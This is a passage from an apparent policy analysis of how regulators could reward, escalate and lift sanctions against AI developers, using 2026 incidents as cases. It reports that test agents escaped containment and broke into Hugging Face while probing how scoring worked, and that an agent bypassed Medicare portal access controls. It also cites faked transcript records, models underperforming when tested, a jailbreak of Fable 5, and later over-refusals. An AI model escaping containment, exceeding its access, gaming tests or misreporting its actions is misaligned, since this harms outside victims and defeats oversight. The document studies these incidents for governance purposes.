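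Braithwaite made an exception for praise and letters of recognition, which he found "rather consistently useful in securing compliance". Regulators can praise a firm at little expense, and the firm cannot easily demand praise in return for complying. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and they could show a regulator's praise to investors. Even an informal reward could therefore be worth a lot of money to them, which would give them a reason to game it.

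There are still arguments for rewarding leaders. A reward could offset a developer's incentive to keep quiet about a stronger safeguard for fear that the regulator will make it compulsory. Rewards can also make tit for tat easier to sustain. In the earlier racing example, where T = 5.5 and R = 3, the required w was 0.83. If a reward raises R to 3.5, the required w falls to 0.57. But if the regulator cannot tell who has earned the reward, a developer that cheats undetected also collects it, so T rises to 6 and the required w falls only to 0.71. That removes more than half the benefit.

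### Two American reward programmes

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. A worksite with a good safety system and low injury rates gets public recognition, and OSHA drops it from routine inspections, though it still investigates deaths and complaints. OSHA has long reported that injury rates at member sites are about half their industries' averages. This does not show that membership makes a site safer, because a site needs low rates to join.

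The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined OSHA's scheme in 2009. Membership had grown from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. The auditors concluded that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified sites took part. Some sites had kept their membership after workers died there. The auditors also concluded that OSHA had not set goals or measures for judging the scheme's results.

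The Environmental Protection Agency started a similar scheme, the National Environmental Performance Track, in 2000. Members needed a good compliance record and had to promise environmental improvements beyond what the law required. In return they got publicity, lighter reporting and a low priority for routine inspections. When the agency's inspector general sampled 30 members in 2007, only two had met all their commitments. The agency's new head, Lisa Jackson, closed the programme in 2009.

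Missing a voluntary target is not an offence, and a member that aims high and falls short may do more good than one that promises only what it already planned to do. A more damaging finding is that members stood out less for their environmental performance than for their willingness to engage with government and the public, as Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) after studying the programme for years. If so, the agency was rewarding firms that liked recognition.

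Both agencies also rewarded good conduct with fewer inspections. Doing the same for AI developers would be dangerous because it could make cheating profitable. In the earlier example, skipping a test earns a developer $290 million and the maximum European fine is $600 million. If the chance of detection is 60 per cent, the expected fine is $360 million and the developer loses money by cheating. If the regulator rewards a trusted developer by inspecting it half as often, and the chance of detection falls to 30 per cent, the expected fine is $180 million and cheating becomes profitable.

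### What AI developers can earn today

Signatories of the European Code of Practice can more easily prove that they comply with the AI Act. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on an approved code until Europe adopts formal technical standards, while a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for the formal standards. This reward has the advantages of being available at the base of the pyramid and costing the public little. But a signatory that does the minimum receives the same benefit as one that does far more, so the reward encourages developers to sign the code but not to exceed its requirements.

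California considered a much larger reward. A 2025 draft of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private bodies certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models. With that protection, people harmed by those models would have borne the losses themselves, and developers would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier.

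Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to do so, although the law takes effect a year earlier. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. If a developer undergoes an audit that meets the state's standards and someone later sues it for harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

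Under SB 813, a developer could tell a jury that it had paid for an audit, but the jury could disregard this. Courts might well have admitted such evidence without the law, so the legal benefit is small. The law also specifies that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system, which rules out official praise, the reward Braithwaite trusted most. However, SB 813 may make audits more credible. A verifier can accept payment from the developer at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result, and it must be free of the developer's control when it reaches conclusions. The agency must also have procedures for suspending verifiers. These rules would help a regulator that later wanted to base rewards on audits.

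SB 813 gives verified developers no preference in state contracts. Contracts would be worth more to a developer than a certificate, and a government buyer can demand evidence that an ordinary customer could not. But an agency that builds its work around one company's model will find it hard to end the contract, so a reward meant to last only while the developer behaves well could become permanent.

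Public ratings can reward safer developers without government involvement. The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index, and Anthropic received the highest grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+. Published grades let developers show that they are ahead of their rivals and embarrass those behind. But the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer.

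### Whether Anthropic's lead spread

No law required AI companies to host outside evaluators when Amodei proposed it on 12 September 2026, so if leaders raise standards for others, his proposal should have had that effect. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On 5 October, however, Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

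Anthropic then moved closer to fulfilling its pledge. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The table lists what each evaluator does and the main limit on its work.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risk, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
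| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months testing whether models subvert their developers' control | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
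| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the six. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

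OpenAI's arrangements are weaker. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases also approves the members of the assessment teams. Responding to the radio station's report, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

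Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord's commitment on outside checks is weaker than that pledge. According to NPR, Google, Meta and the other signatories promised only to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that would cover an accountant reviewing documents.

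Other companies followed Anthropic's lead within weeks, but each did less than the one before. It is hard to credit Anthropic's example for all of this. OpenAI was recovering from the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued it in the same week that it announced the assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fear of sanctions may have influenced OpenAI as much as the wish to match a rival.

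No regulator took the second step of getting other developers to match Anthropic. One could have made METR's terms at Anthropic, including the rights to publish without approval and to dispute redactions, the starting point for every large developer. Doing this after two months might be too soon, because nobody yet knows what the evaluators will find or whether their access is enough. But the terms are already specific enough for an official to ask Google or Meta which ones it would refuse and why.

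### What to check before giving a reward

Before rewarding a developer, the regulator should ask whether its conduct goes beyond what the law requires. A developer that publishes a safety framework in California is only obeying SB 53. The regulator should also ask whether the developer would have done the same without a reward, but it can judge this only from indirect signs, such as how much the practice costs and whether rivals have avoided it.

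The regulator then needs evidence that the practice works, and it may have to see more than the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could show rivals how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. He also said that the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. Both points are reasonable, but a regulator should not reward a developer for evidence the regulator has not read, and it could ask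 to read the full version in confidence.

Regulators should also check that the evaluator is independent. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need and specifies that they should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a regulator should give its report less weight than METR's.

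Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI show how a regulator can learn what an evaluator was unable to check. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the project. A regulator could require developers to grant evaluators this right before receiving any reward, and count a developer's unexplained refusals against it.

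The developer's recent incidents also matter. Anthropic led on using outside evaluators in the same year that its models broke into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A regulator could still praise its use of outside evaluators, as long as the praise named that practice and did not describe the company as safe. OSHA rechecks the sites with its highest status only every three to five years. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, so a reward for a safeguard should lapse with each new major model until someone outside the company has retested the safeguard.

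## Deciding when to escalate, skip steps or ease off

Withdrawing a reward may embarrass a developer, but it does not oblige the developer to fix anything. The regulator needs sanctions for that. The standard rule is to start at the base of the pyramid, move up when the developer does not correct itself, and move back down when it does.

Baldwin and Black write that under Braithwaite's later version of the rule, the regulator disapproves of the breach and fully explains why, treats the firm with respect, and becomes more severe only if the firm makes no genuine effort to meet the standard. A developer that misses a deadline because a repair proved harder than expected should therefore get more time or advice, while one that never assigned an engineer to the repair should get a formal warning.

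Officials often stay at a low level of the pyramid when the rule calls for escalation. They may lack money, fear the political reaction, or not know what the firm has done since the last warning. Some also want enough evidence for the harshest sanction before they use a mild one. In some English fishing cases, officials would send a written warning only if the same evidence would probably have stood up in court. This protects boat owners from careless accusations, but it makes a warning as hard to justify as a prosecution. An AI regulator could set a different standard of evidence for each level, requiring only reasonable suspicion to demand computing logs but proof to impose a fine.

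### When one failure could be catastrophic

Baldwin and Black object that escalating step by step may not be feasible where a failure could be catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to start near the top of the pyramid. A warning gives a firm time to correct itself, which helps only if the firm can do so before the harm occurs. If each level allows 30 days for a reply, and three levels come before the first one at which the regulator can stop a model, a regulator that starts at the bottom needs 90 days to stop it.

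Braithwaite's answer is that starting at the base is a presumption, which a regulator can override for a strong enough reason. There is a case for not overriding it lightly. Baldwin and Black cite the tax researcher Kristina Murphy, who argues that persuasion should come first wherever possible, because people who think an authority is fair are more willing to comply. But a presumption that officials can drop whenever they feel worried gives a developer little protection, so they need a test. Three questions would cover most cases:

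1. **Severity.** Could the failure kill people, disable a service that many people depend on, or expose the private records of a large population?
2. **Reversibility.** Could anyone undo the harm afterwards? A company can switch off a faulty chatbot, but it cannot recall a model that thieves have copied.
3. **Time to harm.** Could the harm happen before the regulator had climbed, one rung at a time, to a measure that would prevent it?

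If the harm would be severe, irreversible and too fast for the normal sequence of steps, the regulator should go straight to the mildest measure that would prevent it. This will usually be an order to stop a test or disconnect a model rather than to close the company. Otherwise the regulator should start at the base of the pyramid, with shorter deadlines where the danger is serious. For example, weak protection against the theft of a model could lead to severe and permanent harm, but if thieves would need a year to exploit the weakness, the regulator has time to ask for a repair first.

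Officials will rarely be sure of the answers. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer about $290 million, so a three-day halt would cost about $29 million. If the halt would prevent a possible harm of $10 billion, it would be worth ordering whenever the chance of that harm was above about 0.3 per cent. This leaves out losses to customers waiting for the model and the goodwill the regulator loses with each false alarm. To preserve goodwill, the regulator could treat the halt as a precaution, with a stated reason, an expiry date, no fine and no entry on the developer's record.

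A legislature can also decide in advance when officials must act. An American banking statute that Baldwin and Black mention specifies what the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar arrangement for models that developers use internally. Each model gets a score for the damage it could do, calculated by multiplying its training compute by ratings from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. A higher score brings tighter controls, such as network isolation, limits on tools and independent audits. The controls also tighten at once if a model crosses a danger threshold that the regulator has declared beforehand, even if its score has not risen.

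Because the factors are multiplied, a fully isolated model would score close to zero however capable it was. Mehta therefore gives the most capable models a small minimum value for reach. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face supports this choice, because the agents involved came from a test environment that OpenAI described as "highly isolated".

Fixed triggers are hard to lobby against in an emergency, and developers can anticipate them. Banks have an established measure of capital, but AI has no measure of danger that is nearly as reliable. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse when they recognised that they were being tested, so a dangerous model might never set off a trigger. A regulator would still need the power to order a halt on its own judgement.

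### Two incidents at OpenAI

Baldwin and Black summarise a different complaint from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, that responsive regulation puts effectiveness ahead of proportionality and consistency because the response depends on the firm's cooperation rather than the seriousness of the breach. A cooperative firm that causes widespread harm is therefore treated more gently than an uncooperative firm that commits a minor breach. OpenAI's two best-known incidents of 2026 are a good test of this complaint, because the harm and the company's conduct called for different responses.

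The Hugging Face breach became public first. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards to measure how well the models could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

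Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own models were the attackers. It announced this the next day. A week later it added that the models had also entered accounts on four other services, and that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved. It published a full technical report on 26 August.

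American officials mostly responded by asking questions. On 9 September Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called its decision to continue testing "reckless" (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published what it had learned.

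The other incident happened earlier but came to light later. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the access controls on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Documents that the government gave to parliament show how slowly news of the breach travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after it knew, through an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency opened the email the next day, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline on 15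 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI notified the agency.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted more facts before telling anyone. He admitted its response "was not good enough" and said it had learned to give notice even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company had already apologised and promised an Australian task force.

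On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor, but announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government would also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. None of these measures was a sanction on OpenAI. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which summarises other outlets' reporting.

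### Whether harm or attitude should set the sanction

The table applies each principle to the two incidents, as if one regulator with a full set of sanctions had dealt with both.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious: agents broke into another company's working systems and entered accounts on four other services | Minor: an agent read non-public statistics and file names |
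| OpenAI's conduct afterwards | Mostly cooperative: it admitted responsibility a day after realising it, helped the victim and paused some training | Mixed: it waited at least 29 days, then gave notice, apologised and answered parliament's questions |
| Rung if conduct decides | An agreed repair plan with dates | A formal warning about the delay |
| Rung if harm decides | A civil penalty | Advice |

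Yeung's objection applies to the Hugging Face breach. A regulator that looked only at OpenAI's cooperation would have imposed no penalty, even though the victim was an outside company that had never agreed to the test. The same regulator would have responded to the Medicare breach more harshly than the damage warranted.

The conduct row depends on facts that nobody outside OpenAI had established. Hawley alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR's assessment could not confirm or refute this because it did not cover when the company found out. If Hawley was right, a regulator that judged by conduct would also have chosen a penalty.

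The result in the harm row depends on what counts as harm. In both cases an agent met a barrier and found a way around it. The Medicare portal happened to hold little of value, and Albanese acknowledged that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. If the regulator judged the risk OpenAI had created instead of the damage that followed, it would probably raise the Medicare breach to a formal warning, the same rung it would choose based on conduct.

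The main reply to Yeung is that a regulator which ignores cooperation will hear about fewer breaches. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. If a developer thinks officials have a 5 per cent chance of finding a breach on their own, and the penalty for a concealed breach is $20 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $1 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the penalty for a reported breach is less than $1 million. To fine a reported breach $10 million without encouraging silence, the regulator would have to fine a concealed one more than $200 million.

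This argument supports a discount for firms that come forward, but not letting them off. The regulator could set a range of fines based on the harm, then choose a fine within it based on the firm's conduct. For a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the range might be $10 million to $250 million, with a developer that reported it promptly paying near the minimum and one that hid it paying near the maximum. For the Medicare breach, the range might be from zero to $1 million. A firm's conduct could then never reduce the penalty for a serious breach to a warning or raise the fine for a minor one to a ruinous level.

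Late reporting should be a separate offence, so that officials do not have to treat delay as evidence of a bad attitude. Australia had no such offence in 2026. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report and that notification was at their discretion. Fining OpenAI for its 29-day delay would have enforced a rule that did not exist. The fair response was to create the rule, which the government plans to do through legislation in 2027. HeadTopics reports that companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would work like the discount.

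Baldwin and Black warn that guidelines of this sort can bury a regulator in procedure and can contain important policy choices that voters never see. The procedure should be manageable with half a dozen developers. The regulator could make the policy choices more visible by inviting comments on the ranges and publishing its reasons in each case. Australia was less open about its review of the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government released the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the response is proportionate.

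### Why sanctions are hard to lift

In Axelrod's game, a player using tit for tat forgives its opponent as soon as the opponent cooperates again, but people who have fought in court do not forgive so quickly. Baldwin and Black point out, as Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised, that harsh sanctions can spoil the relationship that advice and negotiation depend on. The damage may be worst where the firm rejects the rule or the lawmaker's authority, because tit-for-tat enforcement depends on moral support for both, according to *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement*. A developer fined over a test it considers pointless may do the minimum from then on, even if the regulator returns to friendly meetings.

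Officials also have a reason to leave sanctions in place, because they will be blamed more widely if they lift a restriction and an accident follows than if they keep it too long and one company complains. It helps if the regulator and the developer agree at the start of a sanction on the conditions for lifting it, before anyone knows whether the developer will meet them.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a written promise from a firm, usually made to settle a suspected breach without a trial. The firm promises to correct its conduct and comply in future, and it might agree to refund customers, train its staff or pay for an outside audit. The ACCC publishes the undertaking, and the firm cannot change or withdraw it without the ACCC's consent. If the firm breaks its promise, the ACCC can ask a court to order it to comply,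 compensate anyone it harmed and hand over any money it made from breaking the promise.

A court's power to take the gains from a broken undertaking would matter for AI. If a developer broke an undertaking to finish a safety test and gained $290 million by releasing a model a month early, a court could take all of it, whereas California's penalty for one violation would be $1 million. This would still not fully deter developers, because one with a 50% chance of being caught would keep half of the gain on average.

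Some critics of undertakings think a regulator can pressure a firm that wants to avoid a trial into accepting terms that are too broad or that no law authorises. Others think undertakings favour business, because the public loses the chance to see an offender in court. Empirical research on the ACCC's practice found that a regulator can address both concerns if it uses undertakings properly. An AI regulator could limit each term to the suspected breach, consult the victims before accepting, and refuse a second undertaking from a developer that has broken its first. It would also have to refuse vague terms. After the Hugging Face breach, a promise to "strengthen containment" would have been nearly impossible to enforce. OpenAI could instead have promised to let outsiders try to break out of its test environment before each cyber evaluation, and to notify, within 72 hours, any organisation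 whose systems its agents entered.

### What a developer should show first

Clear conditions make it easier to lift a sanction. When American export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it returned after 18 days with a filter against one specific technique, according to Tom's Hardware. Most failures will need broader evidence. Before a regulator lifts a sanction, the developer should show that:

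- **Its account of the failure is complete.** This includes when staff first noticed the problem. The regulator should compare the account with records the agents could not have altered, because METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of what an agent had done.
- **It has told everyone affected and repaired the damage.** The victims should confirm this themselves.
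- **It has searched for similar failures.** OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on its review. That is less than four minutes of revenue at $70 billion a year, so a large developer cannot plausibly claim that a search costs too much.
- **Outsiders have tried to repeat the failure and could not.** They should use the developer's most capable current model, which may find a way out that the earlier one missed.
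- **It has behaved well when it was tempted not to.** Six quiet months are weaker evidence than one major release in which the developer completed every test on time.

Outsiders need many test runs to show that a repair works. If agents would still escape in 1 per cent of runs, a tester who tried 100 times would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no escapes. The tester would need about 300 runs without an escape to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that the agents behave in the test as they would elsewhere, so the regulator should also look at records of ordinary use.

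The regulator can then ease off one step at a time. It might first let the developer restart training, then allow releases again, and end the extra inspections last, since they burden the developer least and would reveal a relapse soonest. Mehta's scheme also relaxes controls gradually, and only as the measured risk falls over several weeks or months.

Each restriction should also have a review date. If the original danger was severe and irreversible, the developer should have to prove at the review that lifting the restriction is safe. Otherwise, the regulator should have to justify keeping it, so that it lapses if the regulator does nothing.

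## Stopping a developer: licence revocation and its substitutes

In Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid, the last resort is to revoke the firm's licence, which ends the business. As of late 2026, no major jurisdiction requires a company to hold a licence before it develops frontier AI, so regulators have no licence to revoke.

### What regulators have instead

China's registration rule comes nearest to a licence, but it covers only services offered to the public, so a company can train a model there and use it internally without registering. In the European Union, a provider can release a model without asking permission, and the Commission acts afterwards if it finds a problem. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials their most powerful models early. The R Street Institute, a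 think tank that favours limited government, points out that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

Other measures could do part of what revocation does:

| Substitute | Who could use it | What the developer keeps | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Its business outside Europe | European companies that built products on the model |
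| Halt order | New York's courts, if RAISE Act 2.0 passes; federal officials, under ARI's proposal | Any model or activity the order leaves out | Customers, and people waiting for a safer version |
| Export control | US Commerce Department | American users and staff, if it can tell who they are | Foreign customers and staff |
| Ban on government purchases | US federal agencies | Its private customers | Agencies and contractors that relied on the model |

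A developer that lost the European market could still sell elsewhere, and one that lost its foreign users could still use the model to speed up its own research. Only a halt order that covered training and internal use would prevent that. Congress had not enacted one by late 2026. Two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

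### Sanctions too large to use

Closing a television station punishes its viewers as well as its owners, so Braithwaite thought a regulator with no other power would almost never do it. Baldwin and Black give the example of a utility company, which knows that a regulator that revoked its licence would have to find someone else to supply the households.

Under English law, if a water company seriously breaches its duties, a court can appoint a special administrator, who replaces the managers and keeps the supply running until a new owner takes over. An administrator at an AI developer could keep the existing models running for customers and stop all new training. But the administrator would need engineers who understood the systems, and most of them would be the developer's own staff, who could leave.

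A widely used AI model is closer to a utility than to a television station, because businesses build their own products on it. Suppose 50,000 businesses rely on a model and each would spend $20,000 to move to another. Shutting the model down would cost them $1 billion. If the regulator expects the developer's breach to cause $300 million of harm, the shutdown would do more damage than the breach, so the developer may not believe the threat of a shutdown. If only 5,000 businesses relied on the model, the cost to them would be $100 million and the threat would be believable.

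The threat of revocation is strongest just after launch and weakens as more customers come to rely on the model. This rewards a developer for signing up customers quickly, before officials have examined the model properly. A regulator could counter this incentive by making it easier for customers to switch, for example by requiring the developer to keep its previous model available for a year. Even then, some businesses might not be able to switch immediately. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company may first have to check its promises to customers, its data rules and its own testing requirements.

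### Freezing a firm's growth

American bank regulators faced this problem with Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, about three days' profit. Taking away its licence would have hurt tens of millions of depositors. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve instead barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could still take deposits and make loans.

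The cap lasted until June 2025. While it was in place, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, the capped bank's largest rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion. The Federal Reserve could also adjust the cap to avoid hurting outsiders. In April 2020 it stopped counting emergency pandemic loans to small businesses toward the cap, so that the capped bank could make more of them.

The regulator could realistically use the cap because existing customers lost little, while the bank lost more each year. But reform was slow. The order called for an outside review by September 2018, and the bank needed almost seven more years to satisfy the Federal Reserve. The delay may show how bad the bank's controls were, or that a regulator has little reason to hurry when it loses nothing by waiting.

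The simplest AI equivalent would bar a developer from taking new customers for a model while letting existing ones keep it. The European Commission could probably order this under its power to restrict a model's availability. Such an order would be severe for a fast-growing company such as OpenAI, whose reported revenue run rate more than tripled between 2025 and September 2026.

A freeze on new customers would leave the developer free to train more dangerous models, so the regulator might cap computing power as well. The cap should apply only to training and automated research. If it covered all computing, the developer could move capacity from customers to its researchers.

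Such a cap would have to be much shorter than the one on Wells Fargo. If rivals double their computing power every year, a developer frozen for one year would have half as much as they do. An eight-month freeze would set it back relative to its rivals about as much as the whole cap set Wells Fargo back relative to JPMorgan. A seven-year freeze would leave it with less than 1 per cent of its rivals' computing power, which amounts to revocation. The cap would slow a developer's research without stopping it, because the developer could still get more from the same computers by improving its methods, which a bank cannot do with a limit on its assets.

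No government had frozen an AI developer's growth by late 2026, but one had forced a developer to withdraw a model. The closest proposal to a growth freeze is in New York's RAISE Act 2.0, which would let the state limit a developer's computing power.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, including those for help with cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending their own systems.

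Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. In Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

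Officials contacted Anthropic the next day and demanded that it fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

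The reason given in the letter was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak separately.

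The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. The table lists what officials and people close to Anthropic told reporters, along with the company's own statements.

| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | It made clear that the release would be the first test of the June executive order | It gave notice several times and nobody objected |
| The jailbreak | It opened up the dangerous cyber abilities of the stronger model | It found minor flaws that weaker models can also find |
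| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking the company to act | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details |
| Response | The company brushed off the concern | It never refused to fix anything |

Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a reason to blame the other side. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* adds a report that the administration had earlier tried to stop the launch, which would contradict Anthropic's version. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* repeats Politico's account that officials tried for about 24 hours to get a voluntary withdrawal. But Jassy raised the alarm only about a day before the letter arrived, so the 24 hours probably include time when officials were talking among themselves.

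In both accounts, officials demanded action by telephone before ordering it. Persuasion and warning together took about a day in the government's account and a little over four hours in Anthropic's. Neither side describes a written warning or a formal chance to reply.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

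The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained, days after Fable's return, that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding.

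Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. These promises may have mattered more to officials than the filter did, because they apply to every later model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

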